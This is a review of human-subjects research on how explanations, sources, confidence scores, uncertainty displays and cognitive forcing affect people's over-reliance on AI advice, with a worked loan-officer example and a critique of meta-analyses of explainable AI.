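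### Sources and contradictions

Factual questions should be easier to check than prices, because someone has usually written the answer down. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer such questions. Participants looked for sources to confirm ChatGPT's answers and took contradictions as a sign that it was unreliable.

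The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Its responses, prepared in advance, gave a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The explanations gave details supporting the answer.

| Added to the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
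|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Sources | Rose, but by less | Fell |

The results for explanations matched the pattern Bansal and colleagues found, while sources helped people with both correct and incorrect AI answers. Participants did not seem to notice this difference. Adding either explanations or sources made them more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

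People relied on wrong answers less when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. For example, a model asked whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo might answer "no" and then list three Games in Paris and two in Tokyo. A reader can spot this contradiction without knowing anything about the Olympics.

This check takes little effort, but users can make it only when the AI happens to contradict itself. In the experiment, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. These contradictions arose naturally on particular questions, and people may have found those answers easier to doubt for other reasons. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to show the same wrong answer with and without a contradiction.

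The reason sources helped is less obvious. Participants clicked on them only 22–28% of the time, and *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may have responded more to the sources' credibility than to their content. But credible-looking links should also make wrong answers more convincing, and reliance on wrong answers fell. Perhaps the minority who clicked found enough errors to lower the average reliance.

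The researchers had also checked that the information in the sources was correct. Kim and colleagues note that AI search tools often cite inaccurate sources and make statements that their sources don't support. A user who follows a link to an unreliable page could become more convinced of a wrong answer, so sources probably help users less in everyday use than they did in the experiment.

### Putting the evidence on the same page

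Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. They asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one about whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI was right about four of them. Participants saw the AI's confidence score beside each verdict and could click to open two documents it had drawn on. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

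One group saw reasons for the verdict. Another saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, such as a conflict between the two documents. The third saw only the verdict and the score.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

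The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts (p = .164), with no sign that the difference depended on whether the verdict was right (p = .909). Warren and colleagues find this hopeful, because earlier rationales had increased over-reliance. Their explanations quoted the relevant passages of the documents, which may have made mistakes easier to find. One participant wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

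However, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Each group made fewer than 300 decisions about wrong verdicts. Even if we treat those decisions as independent, the 4-point difference between the group given reasons for the verdict and the group given no explanation has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. A 10-point increase in over-reliance would be compatible with the data.

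Most people (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Far more people looked at the evidence than had clicked on the links in the earlier experiment. The cost-benefit account would predict this, since the documents were already on the page. But the tasks differed in other ways too. People may assume they should read the evidence in a fact-checking exercise, and they had good reason to, because the AI was wrong half the time.

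Users who saw explanations opened fewer documents, but they did not use significantly more wrong verdicts. Perhaps the quoted passages contained what they needed to know. Relying on the quotes would save time when the AI quotes fairly, but it would be risky when the AI leaves out a passage that contradicts its verdict, because users would have to open the document to discover the omission.

Participants said they based their decisions on the evidence 67.8% of the time, more than on anything else. This doesn't prove that the evidence improved their decisions, because people can be wrong about what influenced them and the experiment had no comparison group without access to the documents. It only tested what explanations add when evidence is available.

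The rates of over-reliance are also hard to compare with those in other studies, because participants could choose to do more research without having to do it or decide that the AI was wrong. A fact-checker with a deadline might use more of the AI's verdicts, right and wrong.

The researchers chose this question because, in a small pilot that asked only whether each claim was true and set no time limit, participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. When two short documents answer the question, checking the AI takes about as long as answering without it. An explanation is more useful when the evidence is long, provided the explanation points to the passage that settles the question.

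People who are given evidence also have to judge whether it is reliable. Warren and colleagues hid the sources of the documents so that participants wouldn't rely on familiar names. Some participants tried to guess the source from the style and format, and some took statistics as a sign that a document was trustworthy. A figure in an unnamed document is no more reliable than the rest of it, so these participants were checking the AI's answer against evidence they couldn't verify.

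## What should users be told when the AI itself is unsure?

Few users have time to check every answer, and a confidence score can help them decide which ones to check. If the bank's system predicts default for two bakers, with 95% confidence for one and 55% for the other, a loan officer with time to read one set of accounts should read the second baker's. But the score doesn't show the officer what to look for in the accounts.

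### When does a confidence score help?

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Of 100 answers given at 70% confidence, about 70 should be right. If only 55 are right, the AI is overconfident, and if 85 are right, it is underconfident.

A calibrated confidence score doesn't always help a user decide which predictions to doubt. Suppose two calibrated systems are each correct on about 80% of applications. The first gives every prediction a score of 80%, while the second gives half its predictions 95% and the other half 65%. If the officer alone is correct on about 75% of applications in each half, the best policy with the first system is to accept every prediction, which gives 80% accuracy. With the second, the officer can accept the 95% predictions and judge the rest alone, which raises average accuracy to 85%.

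The officer gains only because they judge the doubtful half better than the AI does. A trainee who is right 60% of the time should accept even predictions with a 65% chance of being right. A low confidence score helps the trainee only if they can gather more information or pass the application to a colleague.

Users seldom notice when a confidence score is badly calibrated. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of the people who worked with an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. The rate of misuse, or over-reliance, was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with a well-calibrated one. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the AI.

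Keeping a tally would not help much. Of 20 predictions scored at 90%, about 18 should be right. But an AI that is right only 75% of the time still has about a 41% chance of getting at least 16 right, and 16 would not be a suspicious result for a calibrated system. The bank can check this better because it has thousands of past loans with known outcomes.

The bank should also check the scores separately for each kind of business, because they can be calibrated overall but far too high for the baker. Suppose the system gives 100 predictions a score of 70% and is right about 70 of them. If 90 of the applicants are shops and 10 are bakeries, it could be right about 66 of the shops but only 4 of the bakeries.

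### Does it help to know why the AI is unsure?

The AI may be unsure because it has seen few bakeries (epistemic uncertainty) or because similar bakeries have had different outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty). In principle, the officer should respond differently to each. If the AI has seen few bakeries, an officer who knows the trade may do better than the AI, and other officers can ask someone who knows it. If the outcome depends on chance, the officer can't predict it either, so the AI's uncertainty is no reason to prefer the officer's own guess. It would make more sense to offer a smaller loan or require a guarantor.

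Holstein and colleagues tested whether people make this distinction. Their participants, all in the United States, estimated house prices from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the typical household income in the area. They then saw an AI's estimate as a price range, which was wider when the AI was less sure, and could revise their own. The researchers measured reliance as how far people moved towards the middle of the range:

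reliance = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (middle of range − first estimate).

For example, someone who starts at $200,000, sees a range centred on $300,000 and settles on $250,000 has a reliance of 0.5.

In the first experiment, 80 people each priced 12 houses. Half learned that the range reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). Both groups relied on the AI less as the range widened. Among people whose first estimate fell outside the range, reliance fell about one and a half times as steeply in the knowledge-uncertainty group, but this difference could be due to chance (p = .081). Holstein and colleagues still treat the difference as a finding in their conclusion. They also suggest that a medical system facing a rare condition might do best to show only its epistemic uncertainty, but a non-significant trend is too weak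 to support that.

In the second experiment, another 80 people each priced 16 apartments. Everyone saw the range, and half also saw a separate rating of each kind of uncertainty, from very low to very high. Average reliance was 0.48 with the range alone and 0.45 with the ratings added, no clear difference (p = .315). In an exploratory analysis, people who saw the ratings rejected advice more often when either kind of uncertainty was high, although the evidence was borderline for epistemic uncertainty (p = .053). When both ratings were very high, people ignored the advice completely in at least half of their decisions.

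At each level, people responded about equally to the two kinds of uncertainty, but the task gave them little use for the distinction. They could only move towards the AI's estimate or stay where they were. They couldn't research a house, ask a colleague or change the terms of a deal, so the result doesn't show that the distinction is useless.

Holstein and colleagues did not examine whether the final estimates were more accurate, so we don't know whether rejecting more advice helped. In the first experiment, the researchers centered wider ranges further from the true price, so it made sense to rely on those ranges less. But a participant's own guess might have been even further off.

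Showing uncertainty as a range can also mislead people. Someone who guesses $400,000 will probably reconsider if the AI gives a range of $475,000 to $525,000. A range of $250,000 to $750,000 may seem to confirm the guess, even though it would include almost any reasonable guess. In both experiments, people whose first estimate fell inside the range moved less towards its middle. That is sensible, unless apparent agreement from an unsure AI also made them more confident. The experiments did not measure participants' confidence.

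### What do explanations add to a confidence score?

Papantonis and Belle (2023) ran an early test of the combination in *Why not both?*. They gave 112 people eight details about a person, such as age, occupation and education, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $100,000 a year. Participants answered and rated their confidence, then saw advice from an AI that was right in 75% of the chosen cases, and answered again.

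One group saw only the AI's prediction, and each of the other three saw everything the previous group saw plus one more kind of information. The second group also saw a confidence score. The third also saw how often the AI's predictions were right, which was 91% of the time when it predicted lower earnings and 59% when it predicted higher earnings. The fourth also saw feature attributions, both for the person whose earnings the AI was predicting and for its predictions in general.

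| Display | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 70.5% | 77.9% |
| With confidence score | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| With score and track record | 77.6% | 79.9% |
| With score, track record and attributions | 76.7% | 78.3% |

All four groups ended up about equally accurate. The published version of the study, *Why not both?* (2025), concludes that uncertainty estimates were enough to improve accuracy, partly because every group with a confidence score did significantly better than the AI's 75%, while the group with only a prediction did not. But that group finished just 0.6 points behind the group that saw a prediction and a score, so the experiment is weak evidence that the score improved anyone's decisions.

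The attributions improved people's understanding of the AI. In a test at the end, 64.3% of the people who had seen them could identify the detail that most influenced a particular prediction, while nobody in the other groups could. This group was also better at working out which changes would flip a prediction and what the AI would predict for a new person. It was no better at judging whether a prediction was wrong, though the test had only two questions about this.

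Adding information may also have made the score less influential. People who saw only the prediction and the score said they relied on the AI about 19% more when it was sure than when it was unsure. People who also saw the track record, with or without attributions, reported no such difference. Those who saw both the track record and attributions still said they trusted the AI more when it was sure, so they had not simply overlooked the score.

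### Teaching users what the AI is bad at

Another approach is to tell users before they start which cases the AI handles badly. The loan officer might learn that the system weighs recorded figures consistently but has no information about a shop's location. The officer would then have a reason to check a low score for a bakery beside a new railway station.

Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025), in *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, tested this kind of guidance in an experiment whose plan they registered before collecting the data. Showing the AI's uncertainty did not improve people's decisions or their understanding of the AI, compared with showing its recommendation alone. When the researchers also taught people what humans and the AI were each good at, people more often kept a right answer when the AI was wrong.

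Schäfer and colleagues found that overall performance improved to some extent, so greater stubbornness is unlikely to fully explain the increase in correct self-reliance. If the guidance had only made people more stubborn, they would also have rejected more good advice. In exploratory analyses, performance seemed to depend more on the difficulty and type of case than on how good people were with numbers.

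Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) studied people operating a system whose state keeps changing. They report in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* that people and the AI performed better together when the AI's weaknesses were explained to the operators. Knowing these weaknesses in advance may be particularly useful in this kind of work, because an operator has little time to read a new explanation for every recommendation.

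General warnings seem to have less effect. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 418 people in the United Kingdom, tested different introductions to an AI that assessed photographs of moles. One group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer even though the mole was the same. The researchers expected this warning to bring people's trust closest to the AI's actual performance. Compared with an introduction that gave no examples, the warning had some effect on trust in individual predictions, but the effect was inconsistent.

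People who saw the warning learned that the AI was fragile but not which of its answers were wrong. An officer who learns that the system misjudges seasonal businesses knows which applications to examine, while one who learns only that it can be unreliable has to doubt its judgment equally on every application. This may explain why the warning did less than the guidance, but the studies also measured different things. Schäfer and colleagues measured decisions, and Ventura and colleagues measured ratings of trust.

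Ventura and colleagues also conclude that which predictions people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 predictions. On average, which set they saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust in individual predictions and the AI's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were.

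But the set would explain much of the gap even if people never adjusted their trust. For example, someone who always reports 70% trust is 5 points off when the AI is right 75% of the time and 20 points off when it is right 50% of the time. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, so people adjusted their trust much less than the 31% suggests. The study also did not find that their trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases, perhaps because they never learned which predictions were right.

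### When the user, the AI, both or neither is unsure

Papantonis and Belle chose equal numbers of cases in which people tended to be sure or unsure and the AI was sure (at least 80% confident) or unsure (65% or less). The table shows how many percentage points the AI's advice added to people's accuracy.

| User | AI | Prediction only | With score | With track record | With attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
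| Unsure | Sure | +22.3 | +10.7 | +7.1 | +8.0 |
| Sure | Unsure | −2.7 | +0.9 | −1.8 | −2.7 |
| Unsure | Unsure | +5.4 | +8.9 | +8.9 | +6.3 |
| Sure | Sure | +4.5 | −2.7 | −5.4 | −5.4 |

Each figure comes from only about 112 decisions, and many of them could be due to chance.

Advice helped most when the user was unsure and the AI was sure. The confidence score can't be the main reason, because the group that didn't see one gained the most. More likely, people were open to advice and the AI was usually right. They still need to know whether the AI's certainty is justified for this kind of case. Showing people the AI's track record partly tested this. When the AI confidently predicted lower earnings, which it usually got right, people who saw the track record switched to its answer 89% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw only the score. When it confidently predicted higher earnings,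 people who saw the track record switched 41% of the time, compared with 57% for those who saw only the score. These differences were not statistically significant, and the track record did not clearly make final answers more accurate.

When the user was sure and the AI was not, advice made almost no difference. People apparently kept their own answers, which is sensible for an officer who is usually right. An overconfident officer may need information about their own record, such as having been right about only six of their last ten food businesses. *Are You Really Sure?* tested the general idea and found that matching people's confidence to their ability improved their joint performance with an AI and, in some respects, made their reliance on it more rational. A specific fact the officer has missed, such as a lease about to expire, might also change the decision, but the income experiment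 did not test this.

If the officer and the AI are both unsure, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Suppose the officer is right 55% of the time on such applications and the AI 60%, and that they make their mistakes independently. When they agree, they are right only about 65% of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right about 55% of the time, which is little better than chance.

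The officer therefore needs new information, or a decision that is safe either way. If the AI has seen few bakeries, it could suggest asking a colleague who knows the trade. If the outcome depends on chance, it could suggest a smaller loan. The experiments on house prices tested how far people follow an unsure AI, but not whether they look for more information or choose a safer option. Experiments have also tested two other displays, though not specifically when both the user and the AI were unsure. In Khanna and colleagues' study, medical students followed both wrong and right advice less when they saw two possible medicines with probabilities. In fact-checking, showing reasons for the AI's certainty did not clearly change how often people used its wrong verdicts.

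When both are sure, the information that would help depends on whether they agree. If the officer and the AI are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will both be wrong in only about 1% of the cases where they agree. But if both tend to underestimate seasonal businesses, they will be wrong together more often, and neither a high score nor a good rationale will reveal it. A warning that the application differs from those the AI learned from might prompt the officer to check. Everyone in the mole study saw a score for this kind of difference, so the study couldn't show whether it helped.

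If the officer and the AI disagree, each is equally likely to be right in this example. The officer then has good reason to spend time on the accounts, and needs to know which facts led the AI to a different answer. Attributions show some of these facts, but in the income experiment, people who saw them became about 5 points less accurate when both they and the AI were sure. The drop was borderline significant. Papantonis and Belle suggest that people may have relied on the AI too much or had too much information to track.

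## Do explanations add mental effort, and is it worth it?

Anything added to the loan officer's screen takes some effort to read, yet people in experiments usually report that an explanation made their task easier. The explanation may have helped them think, or it may have let them think less. Accepting an AI's answer is the least tiring way to use it, so lower effort often comes with more agreement, whether the AI is right or wrong. Extra effort has come with better decisions mainly when a harder display contained the information needed to answer the question, or when people who thought for themselves were given wrong advice.

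### Effort on the display and effort on the case

An officer who sees a bar chart of the baker's details has to decode it by working out what the length and direction of each bar mean. The officer may then wonder whether two late card payments are very relevant to a business that had not yet opened when they happened. Only thinking about the baker is likely to improve the decision, but the officer has to decode the chart before it can inform that thinking.

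Psychologists who study learning similarly distinguish extraneous load, which comes from how information is presented, from germane load, the effort of building that information into one's understanding. Ahn and colleagues included both in their survey for *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*. For extraneous load, they asked how difficult it was to tell important information from unimportant. For germane load, they asked how much each explanation improved people's understanding of the decision. That second question is about the result of the effort rather than the effort itself, and people can feel they understand an explanation they have misread.

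In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while using explanations to predict an AI's output, such as whether it would label a wine high or low in quality. Students who saw a feature attribution all used the same basic method. They compared the bars pointing each way and chose the side with the larger total, though one student only counted the bars. With a simpler display, which showed the importance of each detail but not its direction, students used three different methods. One method ignored the wine's measurements and considered only which details were important. Some students became confused and stopped using the explanation.

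Adding up the bars made sense in that task because the AI's answer was hidden. The loan officer can already see the prediction, so adding them up would only reproduce it and wouldn't help the officer know whether the baker will repay.

### What each measure misses

Most measures of load don't separate decoding from thinking about the case.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
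| One question about effort or difficulty | How hard the task felt | Whether the display or the case was hard |
| NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six scales | Mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they did | The same, and the combined score can hide a change on one scale |
| Response time | How long people took | Whether they were reading, thinking or distracted |
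| Memory test | How much of the display people retained | Whether they could use it |
| Eye tracking | Where people looked and for how long | What they made of it |

The measures can also disagree. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, showed 398 people one of three explanations of how an AI priced houses. These were a bar chart, a grid of curves that each showed how the price changed with one detail, and a hybrid that kept a few informative curves and turned the rest into bars. The researchers estimated the mental load of a curve by counting its "visual chunks", the stretches its turning points divide it into. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has three chunks.

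People took longest to study the full grid of curves and reproduced it least accurately from memory. Yet their ratings of mental effort averaged 5.77 out of 7 and did not differ between the displays. Abdul and colleagues suggest that everyone found the task demanding, and that people who saw only one display had nothing to compare it with. A designer who relied on the ratings would have concluded that the grid took no extra mental effort.

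The extra reading helped with some questions. People could see the display again while they estimated how much the price would change if one detail changed. Their errors were smallest with the curves and largest with the bars, which required them to do the multiplication themselves. But these people were unusually good with charts, since only about one in five who tried to take part passed the screening test. They also had no advice to accept or reject, so the experiment shows that decoding an explanation can improve people's understanding of an AI, but not that it improves their decisions.

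### Which types feel easiest?

Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, compared more types of explanation. Each of 246 medical students judged six chest X-rays for signs of Covid-19, one without an explanation and one with each of five types. After each X-ray, they rated their mental effort from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Median effort | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
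| None | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds |
| Overview of how the AI works | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 65% | 50 seconds |
| Similar images | 4 | 68% | 60 seconds |
| Why the AI did not give the other answer | 3 | 81% | 39 seconds |
| Highlighted area (feature attribution) | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds |

Every type of explanation lowered the students' effort, and the types that felt easiest also produced the most correct answers. This is weaker evidence for feature attributions than it appears, because students without an explanation did no better than guessing, and a highlighted patch is unlikely to teach someone to read X-rays in half a minute. It may instead have helped them work out what the AI had concluded, and the AI was about 96% accurate in testing. Herm did not measure reliance, but suspected that students relied too much on the simplest explanations, and left the question of whether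 they would notice wrong advice to later research.

The same doubt applies to a "mental efficiency" score that Herm calculated from accuracy, time and effort. The highlighted area scored highest, at 0.34, and no explanation scored lowest, at −0.34. But a student who barely looked at the screen and copied a 96% accurate AI every time would score even higher. Accuracy generally rose as rated effort fell, but the 46 answers that took "extremely low" effort were not the most accurate. That sample is small, but it may be a sign that too little effort reduces accuracy. Herm notes that people can become careless when a task demands too little of them.

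Later experiments also found that explanations can reduce load, but the differences between explanations were smaller. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people used a system based on Bayesian optimisation, which finds good settings in few trials. Explanations lowered their mental demand and made them feel they had performed better, but did not significantly change the combined NASA-TLX score. The three formats did not differ on that score (p = .89) or on any of its scales. Herm's explanation types differed in the information they gave, which may matter more than the format.

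The amount of detail in an explanation may also affect mental effort. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) compared versions of a breast cancer care tool, from one with no explanation to ones with increasingly detailed explanations. It concludes that short, visually clear explanations are the most promising way to reduce mental effort, and that excessive detail can increase it.

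### Eight loans and six displays

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, measured mental load, reliance on the AI and accuracy together. They asked 288 people, most with little experience of lending, to accept or reject eight loan applications. Participants first practised on eight others and learned the right answers. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, a confidence score and its stated overall accuracy of 83%. The other four groups saw all this plus one type of explanation each: similar applicants, a feature attribution, an if-then rule or counterfactuals. After each loan, everyone rated its difficulty from 1 to 7.

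People agreed with the AI about 84% of the time when its confidence was high, compared with 61% when it was low. At high confidence, their odds of agreeing were about 3.4 times as high, and they rated the decision about 0.4 points easier. But the AI was right about only two of the four high-confidence loans, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones.

The decisions also didn't feel much harder when the AI was confidently wrong. People rated the difficulty at about 3.2 when the AI was confident and right and about 3.4 when it was confident and wrong, even though the share of correct decisions fell from 88% to 21%. A loan officer who checks the prediction only when a loan feels difficult would miss most of these errors.

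The scores themselves may have confused people. Cau and Spano calculated them from how undecided the model was, and they ranged from 9% to 85%. Someone who read a score of 9% as the chance that a yes-or-no prediction was right would conclude that the opposite answer was almost certainly correct.

Feature attributions and counterfactuals had similar estimated effects on accuracy, although the paper reports that only counterfactuals raised it. Feature attributions multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 1.4 (p = .035) and counterfactuals by about 1.5 (p = .015). Both missed the stricter threshold of .01 that the researchers set because they were testing several hypotheses, and direct comparisons between the displays found no differences.

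In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers split the loans by whether the AI was right. On the natural reading of their model, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and left them almost unchanged when it was right. Counterfactuals also made participants rate loans the AI got right about half a point easier relative to those it got wrong. Cau and Spano take this to mean that counterfactuals lower mental load when the AI is right.

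A designer would want this pattern, in which people spend less effort on sound advice and more on advice that needs checking. It still needs a planned test, because the analysis involved many comparisons and each group of about 48 people saw only three wrong predictions.

People found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions (p = .015). Explanations that showed similar applicants had almost the same layout as the counterfactuals, a table of three people with the differing details highlighted, but they had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or mental load. If the benefit of counterfactuals is real, it probably comes from the information in the table rather than the effort of reading it.

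### Making people think first

Designers can also ask for more effort directly through cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they see or accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic pauses to interrupt hasty judgements.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them by their flavour and carbohydrate content. Its mistakes came from failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

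One forcing design made people click to see the advice. Another had them answer first, then let them revise their answer. The third made them wait 30 seconds while the system supposedly processed the image. The comparison groups either had no AI or saw the advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove and how they rated the experience from 1 to 5.

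| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Difficulty of the task | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Complexity of the system | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing cut over-reliance by 16 points and recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, but it made no significant difference to accuracy across all meals. Accuracy rose 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong. That should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only 1. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Forcing probably worked partly by making people more reluctant to accept advice in general.

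People rated the forcing designs as more complex but the task as no more difficult. They also gave these designs slightly lower scores for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but these differences could be due to chance. The trade-off was clearer between individuals, as people who liked and trusted their system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

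People who rated the task as harder identified fewer ingredients correctly when the AI was right, but more when it was wrong. Someone who copies every AI answer finds the task easy and does well except when the AI is wrong. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that effort improves decisions mainly when the AI has made a mistake.

### Explanations on request and partial help

Later research makes the benefits of forcing look less certain. According to several 2024 studies cited by Cau and Spano, people who answer first and then revise may improve only because they move closer to the AI's answer, including when it is wrong. Answering first gives people something to compare with the AI's advice, but they may not make the comparison.

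Showing explanations only on request has a similar weakness. It saves effort for people who don't need them, and clicking a button shows some interest. But in the face-matching experiment, people followed even wrong advice more readily when they had asked for it. People who ask for help may want to stop thinking about the problem.

A system can also give partial help by showing an explanation without a recommendation, so users have to draw their own conclusion. According to Cau and Spano, Gajos and Mamykina tried this with nutrition decisions in 2022 and found that people who enjoy demanding thought learned more about the task from such explanations than people who don't.

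Asking users questions is another way to prompt them to think. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared six additions to an AI's advice and found that AI-generated questions did not significantly improve people's performance (p = .302).

### Does it help to enjoy thinking?

Psychologists call a liking for effortful thought "need for cognition" and measure it by asking people how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. If forcing helps only people who already like to think, it could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

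Buçinca and colleagues found some evidence of this when they split their participants into two halves by how much they enjoyed thinking. Forcing reduced over-reliance from 77% to 57% in the half who enjoyed it more. In the other half, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. Without forcing, the people who enjoyed thinking more followed wrong advice more often, partly because the others made more mistakes of their own.

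On another measure, correctly identifying the ingredient when the AI was wrong, the two halves gained about equally. Forcing raised the rate from 8% to 29% in the high half and from 9% to 26% in the low half. The gains differed more only when people also had to choose the best replacement, where the high half improved from 2% to 11% and the low half from 3% to 6%. The researchers tested each half separately, which gives weaker evidence of a difference than comparing the gains directly. The high half also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the immediate explanations, while the low half showed no such preference.

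In the loan experiment, need for cognition made no clear difference. Among people who saw explanations, the half with higher need for cognition had 1.03 times the other half's odds of a right decision (p = .78) and rated the loans 0.08 points easier (p = .47). Both halves said the applicant's details had mattered most to their decisions, followed by the explanation and then the AI's prediction and scores.

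Cau and Spano suggest that the task, with eleven unfamiliar details per applicant, was too complex for this trait to matter. People with the AI's help were right only about 52% of the time, so the differences between them may have been largely due to luck. The experiment also used no cognitive forcing. However, the same researchers found no effect of the trait in an earlier study with explanations on request, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found none in their hard mazes.

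### Effort outside the laboratory

Most research on over-reliance may already include some cognitive forcing. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used a multi-step procedure, in which people typically answer before they see the advice. A loan officer who sees the prediction first doesn't have to answer on their own beforehand, and may accept more wrong advice than these experiments suggest.

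Novices also took part in 20 of the 22. They had to learn to read each display during the experiment, so decoding it probably took them the most effort then. An officer who has seen the same chart every day for a year may read it at a glance and have more attention left for the baker, or may have stopped looking at it. To distinguish these possibilities, a study would need to follow people for months, show them the same information in easy and hard displays, and include enough wrong predictions to reveal whether they are still checking.

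## Does the type of explanation matter across all the studies?

Different experiments have favoured feature attributions, counterfactuals or rationales, and most were too small to answer the question on their own. A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Because the tasks are scored differently, it converts each result into a standardised effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

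If loan officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect size of 0.5 would mean a gain of 5 points.

### How much do explanations add?

Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, all on tasks where each decision was either right or wrong.

| Comparison | Participants | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI advice against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
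| Explained AI advice against unexplained advice | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Explained advice would make the imaginary loan officers about 5 points more accurate than they are alone, but less than 1 point more accurate than they are with unexplained advice, so nearly all the benefit comes from the advice itself. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explained advice would outscore a random person without help about 64% of the time, and would outscore one with unexplained advice about 53% of the time.

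Even the small added gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that its design or reporting distorted the result. Some researchers, for example, dropped participants after assigning them to groups, or did not explain how they had assigned them. Explanations added 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, but without them the overall gain falls to 0.07 and its interval just includes zero. In the comparison with no help, however, the low-risk studies found the larger effect (0.62 against 0.37), a difference that could be chance.

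Haag's work extends *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), which covered nine articles. The earlier meta-analysis estimated nearly the same added gain, 0.07, but had too little data to distinguish it from zero. It also estimated that the true effect in a new setting would probably lie between −0.59 and 0.74. The near-zero average is therefore a poor guide to any particular system, where an explanation might help or harm considerably.

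Results in medicine are similarly mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that tested whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

The two meta-analyses also defined explained advice differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a prediction with a confidence score as explained, while Haag counted it as unexplained. If confidence scores help people, they would raise the estimated effect of explanations in Schemmer's analysis and lower it in Haag's.

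Both analyses measured accuracy, so a gain of 0.09 could come entirely from explanations persuading people to accept more advice. One way to check is to test whether the gain grows with the AI's accuracy, but Haag could not do this with the measures available in the studies.

### Comparing the types

Haag then compared each of three types of explanation with advice given without an explanation. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), made the same comparison with about half as many articles. The table gives the effect sizes from both versions, with their 95% intervals.

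| Explanation type | 14 articles (2024) | 27 articles (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Example-based | 0.18 (−0.43 to 0.80) | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
| Counterfactual | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.39) | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) |

In the larger analysis, feature attributions are the only type with a gain clearly above zero. This doesn't show that they work best, because the test comparing the three types found no significant difference (p = .49). The interval for counterfactuals is wide enough that they could be nearly twice as helpful as feature attributions, or harmful.

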